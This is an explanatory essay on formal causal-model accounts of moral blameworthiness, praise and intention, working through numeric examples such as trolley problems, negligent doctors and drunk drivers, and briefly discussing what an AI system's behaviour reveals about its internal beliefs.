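### Counting everything the agent would lose

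Another way to avoid nested counterfactuals is to count all the expected utility that the agent would give up by choosing the alternative. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) does this when it adapts the definition to causal games, which are causal models containing several agents with their own decisions and utilities. In this version, the extra cost of an alternative d′ is the agent's expected utility under the action taken, d, minus its expected utility under d′. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly and risks breaking something. The chance of a breakage is 1/3 if it moves quickly and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 2 either way, so there is no reduction for cost, and its degree of blameworthiness is 1/3.

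This version needs only the expected utility under each action separately, so it is interventional. But it seems to count the wrong things as excuses, since it makes a murderer less blameworthy the more he stands to gain. Suppose a man kills a relative for an inheritance worth 100 to him, and would otherwise have got nothing. Then δ = 1 for the death and the "extra cost" of not killing is 100, so the parameter that plays the role of N must be above 100. If it is 110, his degree of blameworthiness is 10/110, or about 0.09. With the same parameter and an inheritance worth only 10, his degree of blameworthiness would be about 0.91.

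The rescue example has the same problem. Because the bystander values the victim's survival at 20, her expected utility is 10 if she does nothing and 19 if she helps. Helping is better for her overall, so her blame stays at 0.5. If she were indifferent to the victim, helping would have an extra cost of 1 and her blame would be 0.45. If she hated the victim so much that his survival was worth −8 to her, her expected utility would be −4 if she did nothing and −9 if she helped. The extra cost would then be 5, and her blame would fall to 0.25, even though hating the victim shouldn't excuse letting him die.

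The original definition can avoid these results because the modeller chooses which variables count as costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe these variables as features of an action, such as whether it is difficult or dangerous, and a lost inheritance isn't a feature of that kind. But their two formal conditions would not exclude it. If killing is the natural course, losing the inheritance leaves the murderer worse off, and the variable satisfies both conditions. The modeller has to exclude it, based on a view of which losses can excuse someone. That judgement would be hard to replace with a simple rule, such as never counting money, because many people would accept that a worker who kept quiet about a safety problem had a partial excuse if she would have lost her job for reporting it.

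Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, also count all the utility. They built a system that learns models of moral decisions from data and uses them to calculate degrees of blameworthiness. They define the cost of an action as its expected utility with the sign reversed, and say that this gives the same blame as the original definition. This is true in their models because they treat every outcome that affects utility as a cost variable. The first of the two conditions above would rule out that choice whenever some action leads to a better result than the natural course.

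In one experiment, Hammond and Belle asked people what they would do in 30 variants of the trolley problem and learned a utility function from the answers. They then considered a case where 100 people are on the main track and the agent can't tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or the agent's family. When the probability that they were family rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent's blame for letting the 100 die fell from 0.153 to 0.110, because acting had become more costly. The direction seems right, but the participants only said what they would do, not how much they would blame anyone, so these numbers illustrate the formula but don't test it.

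### Choosing N

In the original definition, the lower limit on N is the cost of the highest-cost action. Setting N just above that limit would be risky, because that action may be useless. In Hammond and Belle's version, the lower limit is the expected utility of the best action available. They set N to 1 in most of their calculations and to 1.1 times their lower limit in one.

Suppose an agent has a single alternative with δ = 0.8 and an extra cost of 4. With N = 5, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16. Now suppose the agent also has an option that costs 50 and does nothing to prevent the outcome. The agent isn't to blame for not taking this option, because its δ is 0, but N must now be above 50. If we set N to 51, adding the useless option more than quadruples the agent's blame for not taking the original alternative, to 0.8 × 47/51, or about 0.74.

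One reply is that N is a judgement about the situation and shouldn't be calculated from the list of costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary between situations, and they say that its size measures how important we judge cost to be. Someone who thinks 51 is the right value can use it from the start, and adding the useless option then changes nothing.

However, this doesn't help someone who thinks that 5 is the right value, because the useless option rules that value out. The requirement on N only keeps the fraction from becoming negative, so we could replace negative fractions with zero and let N take any positive value. N would then be the extra cost at which an alternative becomes too much to ask. The useless option would make no difference, and Bob could be entirely blameless, which the original formula never allows.

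N also has to be on the same scale as the utilities. If we double every utility and leave N alone, the same sacrifice reduces blame by twice as much. So we can compare two people's degrees of blameworthiness only if we can compare how heavy a burden acting otherwise would have been for each.

### Negligence and difficulty

A well-known test in American negligence law also compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it prevents. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand suggested that liability depends on whether B, the burden of taking adequate precautions, is less than P × L, the probability of an accident times the size of the loss. For a particular precaution, the relevant probability is δ, the amount by which that precaution would have reduced the risk.

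The main difference is that the formula for blameworthiness does not include L, the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and reduces the probability of a loss by 0.8. If the loss is 100, the precaution saves 80 on average, and it is negligent not to take it. If the loss is 3, the precaution saves only 2.4, and it isn't negligent to skip it. With N = 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.48 in both cases. The size of the harm affects the result only if we choose a larger N for worse outcomes. That seems sensible, since a ruined suit might excuse someone for not rescuing a stranger's hat from a pond, but not for leaving a child to drown.

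Hand's test also gives a yes-or-no answer. Under the test, skipping a precaution that costs more than it saves is never negligent, whereas the degree of blameworthiness for skipping it is small but not zero. For example, if a precaution costs 4 and reduces the probability of a loss of 100 by 0.01, it saves 1 on average, so skipping it is not negligent. With N = 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.006.

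Dana Nelkin's *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016) starts from the everyday assumption that blame and praise come in degrees, and relates the degree of blame to how difficult it would have been for the agent to do otherwise. In the formula, difficulty lowers δ if the agent might have tried and failed, because the alternative was then less likely to prevent the outcome. It raises the cost if the alternative would have been exhausting or frightening.

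Some difficulties don't clearly count either as costs of an action or as limits on which actions are available. Suppose someone freezes in panic and can hardly bring herself to press an alarm button, although pressing it would be quick and painless. δ compares what would happen if she pressed the button with what would happen if she didn't, and doesn't depend on how hard it was for her to choose to press it. Her panic therefore reduces her blame only if the modeller counts it as an emotional cost or decides that pressing the button was not really an option for her.

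### Experiments on effort

*Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 717 participants on how effort affects judgements of responsibility, and checks the results on data from another 99. *Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) describes the task and reuses it with language models. Two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength and uses some percentage of it, called their effort, so the force they produce is strength times effort. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. Participants see all these numbers and rate how much blame or credit each contestant deserves, from 0 to 10.

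In the 2023 experiments, how much effort the contestants actually made, combined with how much they could have made, best predicted people's ratings. But the ratings from most of the ten language models, which are now several generations old, depended mainly on force.

The formula for blameworthiness does not obviously use both of these factors. Suppose both contestants have strength 5 and the box weighs 5. Ann uses 20% of her strength and Beth uses 60%, so their combined force is 4 and they fail. Either of them could have made the lift succeed by using another 20% of her strength. If each knew how hard the other would try, δ = 1 for both. If cost is proportional to effort, the extra cost is also the same for both, so the formula gives them equal blame. But if people also care about actual effort, they should blame Ann more, because she tried less hard.

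The formula gives that result if we assume that extra effort costs more the harder someone is already working. Going from 60% to 80% would then cost Beth more than going from 20% to 40% would cost Ann, so Beth would get less blame. The experiments therefore don't refute the formula, but they suggest it needs a cost function of this shape. We can learn little from them about larger sacrifices such as Bob's, since nobody in them faces danger and the only harm is a failed lift.

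### Praise

For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reverse the role of cost. A higher cost should increase praise, because we admire people more for helping others at great cost to themselves. But agents shouldn't get extra credit for unnecessary effort, so the formula uses the lowest cost of any action at least as effective as the one taken. Agents get no praise for outcomes they did not intend.

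Let a₀ be the default action, let δ now be how much more probable the agent's action makes the good outcome than a₀ does, and let a′ be the cheapest action that is at least as effective. M is a parameter like N. For an intended outcome, the degree of praiseworthiness in the full version of the paper is

δ + max(0, (1 − δ) × (M − c(a₀) + c(a′)) / M).

The score is meant to be between 0 and 1, but it can be larger. Suppose δ = 0.5, M = 10, the default costs nothing, the agent's action costs 5, and no cheaper action does as well. The formula then gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 15/10 = 1.25. Whenever a′ costs at least as much as the default, the fraction is at least 1, so the score is at least 1 however little difference the action made.

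The formula was meant to fix this problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out in the shorter version that a simpler formula, δ × (M − c(a₀) + c(a)) / M, can exceed 1, and they refer readers to the full paper for a better one. The first M in the numerator of the full paper's formula is probably a slip. Without it, the fraction is (c(a′) − c(a₀)) / M, and the example gives 0.75. Praise then equals δ when a′ costs no more than the default, and it rises towards 1 as the extra cost approaches M. The max also has a clear purpose in this version, since it stops an action that costs less than the default from reducing praise below δ.

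Some evidence suggests that people reward effort itself. Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2025), in *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, used the design of the earlier responsibility experiments but asked 360 participants to award bonuses. The bonuses depended only on how much effort the contestants actually made, not on how much they could have made. In two further experiments with 358 participants, some contestants were told how hard to try. Participants still rewarded effort, but they paid more attention to the exact amount when the contestants had chosen it themselves.

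These results support the idea that cost should increase praise. They give less support to the rule that discounts unnecessary effort, because participants did not seem to compare what the contestants did with what they could have done. But a bonus is not quite the same as praise. Xiang and colleagues suggest that people may use bonuses to encourage future effort, whereas judgements of responsibility are about what caused a past result.

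## Whose beliefs count

Every probability in the degree of blameworthiness comes from an epistemic state. The definition allows any epistemic state, whether it describes what the agent believed, what a careful person would have believed, or what the statistics show. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice to whoever is judging, but they give two examples where the agent's own beliefs seem to be the wrong choice.

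In one case, a man drinks several bottles of beer, drives, and runs over a pedestrian. He had believed an accident was unlikely. In the other, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The doctor believed the drug was safe, but only because he was too lazy to read the literature he had received, which warned about this condition. The driver could have walked home, and the doctor could have prescribed nothing. The numbers below are illustrative.

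| Agent | Beliefs used | Probability of death, given what he did | Probability of death otherwise | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | His own | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Driver | Those he should have had | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Doctor | His own | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Doctor | Those he should have had | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The doctor is blameless if we judge him by his own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the literature, which give a degree of blameworthiness of 0.29.

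The driver's blame rises twentyfold but is still only 0.02, because most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. A larger N can't raise it, since cost can only reduce blame. The formula assigns little blame for any death that results from a small risk, however reckless the agent was. One reply is that we mainly blame drunk drivers for endangering people. If φ is "he drove while unfit to drive", δ is 1 whether or not he hit anyone.

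### The price of each standard

If we judge agents by their own beliefs, they can avoid blame by not bothering to find out what their actions might do. This standard can also be too harsh. Suppose a man sticks pins in a doll, certain that this will kill his neighbour, and the neighbour happens to die that night. For the death, δ is 1 by the man's own beliefs but 0 by any sensible ones.

If we use the beliefs the agent should have had, we have to decide how much he should have found out. Most people would expect a doctor to read a warning sent to him, but fewer would expect him to find one in an obscure foreign journal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people will disagree widely about what a "reasonable" person's probabilities and utilities should be.

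Using the facts instead of anyone's beliefs would be unfair to people who could not have known them, though it would avoid this disagreement. In an example from Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, someone puts sugar in a friend's tea without knowing that it contains arsenic. If the dose is certain to kill, δ is 1 based on the facts, but roughly 0 based on either the agent's own beliefs or a careful person's. Alvarez and Littlejohn report little disagreement that this kind of ignorance is an excuse when it isn't the agent's fault.

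The epistemic state also contains a utility function, so the same choice arises for costs. Suppose a woman who is terrified of spiders fails to reach into a spider-filled cupboard for a friend's medicine, and the friend dies. The cost of reaching in would have been 8 for her, but it would be 1 for most people. With δ = 1 and N = 10, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.2 by her own utilities and 0.9 by ordinary ones. Many people would want to judge the careless doctor by a careful person's probabilities but this woman by her own utilities. The definition allows that combination but gives no reason to prefer it.

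### Culpable ignorance

Philosophers discuss cases like the doctor's as cases of possible culpable ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes a common view that people are to blame for an action only if they were aware of what they were doing and of its moral significance, or were culpable for their ignorance. According to the entry, many philosophers deny that this awareness is necessary.

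A popular explanation of the exception is "tracing". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes it as deriving responsibility from an earlier time when the agent did meet all the conditions. For the doctor, that would be when he put the literature aside.

We can calculate δ for that earlier decision using his own beliefs at the time. Suppose he thought there was a 2% chance that the literature contained a warning relevant to this patient, in which case the drug would kill with probability 0.30. If there was no warning, or if he read it and withheld the drug, the probability of death was 0.01. Not reading then gave a probability of death of 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0158, compared with 0.01 for reading, so δ is about 0.006. That is about a fiftieth of the 0.29 we get from the beliefs he should have had when prescribing.

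Tracing works better for the driver, who was sober when he ordered his first beer and may have known that driving home drunk would carry a risk of 0.02. If he thought there was a 50% chance that he would drive, δ for drinking is 0.01, ignoring the small risk of driving sober.

If the doctor was sure that the literature contained nothing important, then on the tracing account he is not to blame for not reading it either. We would have to look further back, perhaps to a course on drug safety that he skipped, and he may not have realised that the course was important. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, calls the view behind this search volitionism. On this view, people are to blame for not knowing something only if they realised at the time that they ought to find out more. Critics worry that hardly anyone who acts in ignorance would then be to blame. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account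 of culpable ignorance*, argues that the tracing account relies on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes one based on the agent's capacities.

Wieland contrasts volitionism with attributionism, which makes us culpable whenever our ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. An attributionist could say that the doctor should have had the beliefs of a doctor with proper concern for patients, while Rudy could use the beliefs that this doctor was capable of forming. Both give 0.29 for the lazy doctor. They differ for a doctor who cares deeply about patients but forgets to read the warning. He was capable of remembering, so he would still get 0.29 on Rudy's view, but his ignorance doesn't come from a lack of concern, so an attributionist could excuse him.

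We may not need tracing. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* considers whether models of recklessness or negligence could replace it in cases of culpable ignorance. Using a careful doctor's probabilities is close to a negligence model, because we judge the prescription directly and don't need to find an earlier decision to blame.

### Averaging over models

Once we have chosen an epistemic state, the two probabilities in δ are averages over its causal models, weighted by how likely each model is.

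Suppose one doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a drug kills everyone who takes it and a 50% chance that it is harmless. Another is sure that it kills a random half of patients. Nobody dies without the drug. Each doctor gives it to a patient, who dies, and δ is 0.5 for both doctors.

For a single dose this seems right, since each doctor took the same gamble with the patient's life. But the doctors' situations differ in other ways, and δ reflects some of these differences if we describe the case more fully. If each doctor treats ten patients at once, δ for "at least one patient dies" is 0.5 for the doctor who is unsure about the drug, but about 0.999 for the one who is sure that it kills half of patients. For "all ten die", the figures are 0.5 and about 0.001.

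The unsure doctor could also have learned more before acting. Suppose a laboratory test with a cost of 1 shows whether the drug is the deadly kind. Withholding the drug means a week of exhausting nursing, with a cost of 8, and N = 10. Each doctor's blame for not withholding the drug without testing it is 0.5 × 2/10 = 0.1. But the unsure doctor could have tested the drug and withheld it only if it was deadly, at an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. That alternative also has δ = 0.5, so his degree of blameworthiness is 0.5 × 5/10 = 0.25. The other doctor would learn nothing from the test, so his stays at 0.1.

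*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies how people revise causal beliefs when they act repeatedly. In its framework, the true model stays the same in every period, but the context is drawn at random each time. After one death, the unsure doctor should therefore conclude that the drug always kills, so δ for treating the next patient is 1 for that doctor and still 0.5 for the other.

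Experience does not always correct a mistake. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing the sun would not rise without it. Because they never miss a day, they never see evidence against this. A doctor who bled every patient with a fever could be in the same position. Suppose 30% of his patients die, he believes that 60% would die untreated, and the true figure is 10%. Then δ for each death is 0 by his beliefs but 0.2 by the true rates. Everything he sees fits his beliefs, and to test them he would have to withhold a treatment he thinks saves lives, so it is hard to say that he should have known better.

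People may also fail to average over the models they consider possible. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, describe an experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann in which participants did not know which of two models determined the outcomes. When participants had to work out each model's predictions themselves, they used only the more likely model, although they acknowledged that the other might be right. Someone who reasoned this way, and thought a drug had a 60% chance of being harmless and a 40% chance of always killing, would act as if δ for giving the drug were 0, although averaging gives δ = 0.4. "The agent's own beliefs" could mean the probabilities this person would state or the ones that guided the action.

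### Sets of probabilities

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest exploring the use of a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set could represent the beliefs of experts who disagree, or of an agent with too little evidence to settle on one distribution. Each distribution gives its own value of δ, so δ becomes a range of values, which is an interval if the set includes all mixtures of its members.

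Suppose one expert puts the probability of death at 0.10 with a drug and 0.05 without it, while another, who thinks the patient is frailer, puts it at 0.30 and 0.20. The experts' values of δ are 0.05 and 0.10, and mixtures of their views give everything in between. We have to subtract within each view before looking for the smallest and largest δ. If we combined one expert's figure for the drug with the other's figure for no drug, we would get an interval from 0 to 0.25, and most of the values in it don't follow from either expert's view or any mixture of the two.

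The order also matters when there are several alternatives. Suppose an agent presses a button that is certain to kill, when exactly one of two other buttons was safe. The set contains every probability p that the left one was safe. δ is p relative to the left button and 1 − p relative to the right, so each can be anything from 0 to 1. But the larger of the two is never below 0.5, so leaving cost aside, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is between 0.5 and 1.

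With sets, we can also distinguish ignorance from known randomness. A doctor with no idea how likely it is that a drug always kills has a δ that ranges from 0 to 1, while one who knows that it kills half of patients has a δ of exactly 0.5. But we can't always rank people by blame. If one agent's interval is 0.2 to 0.4 and another's is 0.25 to 0.35, neither is clearly more to blame.

### Working out beliefs from choices

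To judge people by their own beliefs, we need a way to find out what they believed. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how to derive an agent's beliefs from their preferences between interventions. If the preferences satisfy five axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution over contexts and a utility function for which the agent always prefers the intervention with higher expected utility.

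The method relies on cases of indifference. Suppose we ask the agent at the lever whether they would rather just pull it, or pull it and also ensure by separate means that the five survive. An agent who thinks pulling the lever already saves the five sees no benefit in the addition, and so is indifferent.

However, an agent who doesn't care whether the five survive is indifferent too. Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent's preferences determine the causal model, in the contexts the agent considers possible, only if the agent is never indifferent between different values in this way. This is a serious problem for judging blame, because we can't use the method to find out what a callous agent believed would happen to the victim.

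Their axioms also rule out uncertainty about the equations, so the agent can be unsure only of the context. This matters less than it seems to, because if the agent thinks the lever may have rusted through, we can add a background factor for rust without changing δ.

Preferences can reveal beliefs that experiments couldn't test, because the method allows actions that depend on background factors. On the two-button machine, one plan is "press 1 if the hidden coin shows 1, and otherwise press 0", and another is always to press 1. The two plans are equally good in model 1, so someone who prefers the first must think the choice of button can matter, as it does in model 2.

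Ambuehl and colleagues point out that deriving beliefs this way would take too many choices to be practical. They describe a simpler approach by Ambuehl and Huang, who asked people directly for their probabilities under every intervention on three two-valued variables. The answers predicted people's choices well, but the causal diagrams people drew did not. δ requires only the probability of the outcome under each available action, so asking directly could be enough, at least for people with no reason to lie.

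### An AI system's internal model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an AI system's behaviour reveals about its beliefs (the probabilities implied by its internal causal model). They assume that the system chooses whatever its model ranks highest, and that it is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it.

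These assumptions don't determine what it believes about new environments. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a second drug then fixes the patients' blood pressure, which used to vary. Two internal models fit all the earlier data equally well but disagree about what happens next:

| Internal model | Probability of a good result with treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
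|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Suppose the first model is true but the system has the second. It will choose treatment 0, and δ for a bad result is 0 by the system's own beliefs but 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by the true probabilities. The system is like the doctor who didn't read the warning, except that its earlier data contained no warning.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much the data limit what the system could believe. Here, it could believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better, so an observer can't predict its choice. Data from more environments can narrow this range. If all we know is that some mechanism will change in an unspecified way, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

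They also consider what the system believes about harm, defined as the probability that a patient does badly under the chosen treatment but would have done well under the other. This is a probability of necessity and sufficiency, so even a grounded system's behaviour generally gives only a range for it. The limits they print for this range are wrong, because they put the harm at 1 when both treatments always work, and it must then be 0. Tian and Pearl's limits, with "does badly" as the outcome, correctly give 0.

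### Learning the probabilities from data

Hammond and Belle (2018) instead learned the probabilities from records of decisions and their results. Their system fits a joint distribution over contexts, decisions and outcomes, stored in a form that allows fast calculation. To derive interventional probabilities from observed ones, they assume the recorded context includes every direct cause of the decision. They can then calculate the probability of φ under action a by finding how often φ follows a in each kind of context and averaging over the contexts.

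They tested the system in three areas:

- **Lung cancer.** From 100,000 simulated cases, the system closely recovered the treatment strategy that had generated them. When doctors used only one diagnostic test, it gave blame of 0.013 for choosing a CT scan and 0.000 for choosing a more accurate but riskier procedure.
- **Teamwork.** The data came from over 1,000 people playing a game about assigning tasks. The system learned roughly how often players used each strategy. But it estimated utilities by assuming that people more often choose what makes them happier, and the players' reports of their happiness did not clearly bear this out.
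- **Trolley problems.** In all 30 arrangements of people on the tracks, the decision that the system rated most likely was the one that most survey participants had chosen.

In the earlier case where the agent's family might be on the side track, blame for their deaths after flipping the switch rose from 0.264 to 0.554 as the probability that they were there rose from 0.3 to 0.6. Blame should rise with that probability, but both figures are too high. Participants had read that the switch works only 60% of the time, so flipping it would kill the family with probability 0.18 in one case and 0.36 in the other, and blame can't exceed those values. The excess is probably due to a lack of data, since there were only 360 answers, or 12 for each arrangement.

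A distribution learned this way describes roughly what someone should believe after studying the records, not what any particular agent believes. It therefore suits the reasonable-person standard better, provided the agent could have been expected to know what the records show.

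## What the agent intended

An agent who pulls the lever in the trolley problem has δ = 1 for the death of the person on the side track, whether he does it to save the five or because he hates that person. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately to distinguish the two cases. They assume that agents maximise expected utility, and they infer an agent's aims from what he would have done if some effects of his action had been certain to happen anyway.

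Separate definitions cover intending an action, intending to affect some variables, and intending a particular result. All three use expected utility. The expected utility of an action a, written EU(a), is the sum, over all causal settings, of Pr(setting) × U(the world if the agent does a).

### Intending an action

An agent did a intentionally, and not by accident, if three conditions hold:

- The agent actually did a.
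- The agent had at least one other action available.
- EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every available action a′.

Because of the second condition, a person with epilepsy does not intend a seizure. If someone acts with a gun to his head, whether he intends the act depends on whether the modeller counts refusing as an available action.

The third condition deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man thought it very unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle, so he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, and he did not do so intentionally.

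The condition is too strict for people who act against their own judgement. A smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking it the worse option does so on purpose, but by this definition she does not intend to light it.

We could assess blame using either the agent's own beliefs or the beliefs he should have had, but to assess intention we need his own. If we used the probabilities that the careless doctor should have had, prescribing the drug would no longer maximise his expected utility, and we would have to conclude that he did not intend to prescribe it.

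### Intending to affect an outcome

We can't reliably tell whether an agent intended an outcome by asking whether he would still have acted if his action had made no difference to it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why with the case of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Going to jail would lower Louis's utility by 200, and we can suppose he thinks the risk is 10%.

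If Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing, the simple test works. Louis would not have planted the bomb if Rufus had been going to die anyway, but he would have planted it whatever was going to happen to Sibella. Now suppose each death is worth 50. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. By the simple test, he intends neither death, although he wants both.

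The solution is to consider sets of outcomes. Let EU(a′, O as under a) be the expected utility if the agent does a′ but, in every causal setting, the variables O take the values they would have had in that setting under a. An agent intends to affect O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ for which two conditions hold:

- EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ as under a) for some a′ in the reference set.
- EU(a) > EU(a′, O* as under a) for every a′ in the reference set and every O* that contains only some of O′, or none of it.

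In words, if the outcomes in O′ were going to turn out as they would under a anyway, the agent would have no further reason to do a, and no smaller part of O′ would be enough. The reference set contains the alternatives we compare a with, and the only one here is not planting the bomb. Planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to Louis in both versions of the story.

| Deaths that happen anyway | Not planting, if only Rufus's death has value | Not planting, if both deaths have value |
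|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

If Louis values only Rufus's death, that death alone is enough to make him stop, so he intends to affect only that. If he also values Sibella's death, it takes both deaths to make him stop, so he intends to affect both. The second condition is needed to exclude Sibella's death in the first case, where both deaths together would also make him stop even though he doesn't care about hers.

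### The reference set

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject comparing a with every other available action. Their reason is an example in which a philanthropist called Daniel chooses between two programmes. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses programme 1, which has a net value of 8.

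| What happens anyway | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools get support | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics get support | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both programme 2 and doing nothing, the 5 schools are enough to make Daniel switch to programme 2, so he intends to affect only the schools, even though he cares just as much about clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, it takes both the schools and the clinics to make him switch, so he intends to affect both.

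The two answers fit different questions. The schools explain why Daniel chose programme 1 over programme 2, while the schools and the clinics both explain why he gave money at all.

Large reference sets have other odd results. Suppose an assassin has two equally good rifles and fires the left one. If the reference set includes firing the right one, he does not intend to affect anything by firing, because he has no reason to prefer the left rifle even when no outcome is fixed in advance. Large sets can also create intentions. Most people would do better by robbing a bank than by eating breakfast if they were certain to stay out of prison, so if the reference set includes robbing a bank, they eat breakfast intending to stay out of prison.

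But comparing an action only with doing nothing can miss part of what the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who could save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to his utility and any rescue subtracts 1, but saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. He therefore saves George, for a utility of 9 rather than 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends only to save George. But if his shoes were going to be safe whatever he did, he would save Tom and Jim, for a utility of 19. So if we add saving Tom and Jim to the reference set, he also intends to protect his shoes.

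Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the actions that seem appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the default and the socially best action. This is sensible, but it means that two people who agree about everything an agent believed and wanted can still disagree about what he intended.

### Intending a particular result

A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, we would not say that the surgeon intended the death. The third definition therefore picks out a value of the variable. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if:

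- The agent intends to affect O by doing a.
- Pr([A←a](O = o)) > 0, so the agent thinks that this result is possible.
- EU(O←o) ≥ EU(O←o*) for every other result o* that the agent thinks is possible under a.

EU(O←o) is the expected utility if an intervention sets O to o and everything else follows its natural course. The surgeon prefers the patient's survival to the patient's death, so he intends survival, even if he thinks it has only a 30% chance.

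Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it strange to say that the surgeon intends to cure the patient when the chances are low. They would say that the surgeon "hopes" to, as someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win. But a sniper who shoots with a 30% chance of hitting his target surely intends to kill. A more serious problem is that only the best possible outcome counts as intended. Someone who buys a lottery ticket would be happy with any large prize, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that it may make sense to include all reasonably good outcomes.

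### The trolley and the loop

In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people. A diverted trolley would still kill them if the body of the man on the side track did not stop it. Pulling the lever saves five and kills one, as in the standard version, but people typically judge it less permissible.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the loop with three variables: whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops. Hitting the man causes both his death and the trolley's stopping. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each death, so pulling the lever is worth −1. The agent intends to affect an outcome if leaving the lever alone would be worth at least −1 were that outcome to happen anyway.

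| Version | What happens anyway | Leaving the lever alone | Does he intend to affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five survive | 0 | Yes |
| Side track | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop | The trolley stops | 0 | Yes |
| Loop | The trolley hits the man | −1 | Yes |
| Loop | The man dies | −6 | No |

In the loop case, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend him to die. Without the collision, his death would not stop the trolley, so it gives the agent no reason to leave the lever alone.

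This depends on having separate variables for the collision and the death. If one variable covers both, the man's death stops the trolley, so the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think one variable is appropriate if the agent cannot even imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how finely the agent distinguishes events. A bomber could say, for example, that he intended to blow his victims apart but not to kill them.

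*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that intending one outcome should not automatically mean intending another that the agent believes to be equivalent. Otherwise, agents would count as intending too many of the side effects they foresee. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can distinguish such outcomes, but only if the modeller gives each its own variable.

Which outcomes an agent counts as intending can also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a student studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10, which will lead to a job also worth 10. If she were going to get good grades anyway, she would get the job too and wouldn't study. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. So by the definition she intends to get good grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who credit the example to Sander Beckers, fix this by adding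 a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If the 10 attaches to that feeling, she would stop studying only if she were going to get both the feeling and the job anyway, so she intends both.

### Experiments on intention

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, tested an earlier version of this approach. That version has no reference set and defines an agent's intention as a smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the model would change the agent's best plan.

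One hundred people recruited online saw 11 versions of the ordinary side-track problem. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother. In every version analysed, the agent, a man called Hank, threw the switch. Participants answered yes or no to whether this was morally permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether they thought Hank believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones matter.

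In all 11 versions, participants were more willing to say that Hank acted to save people than to kill them. They saw an intention to kill most often when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. They also found throwing the switch more permissible when it saved more people and when it killed fewer.

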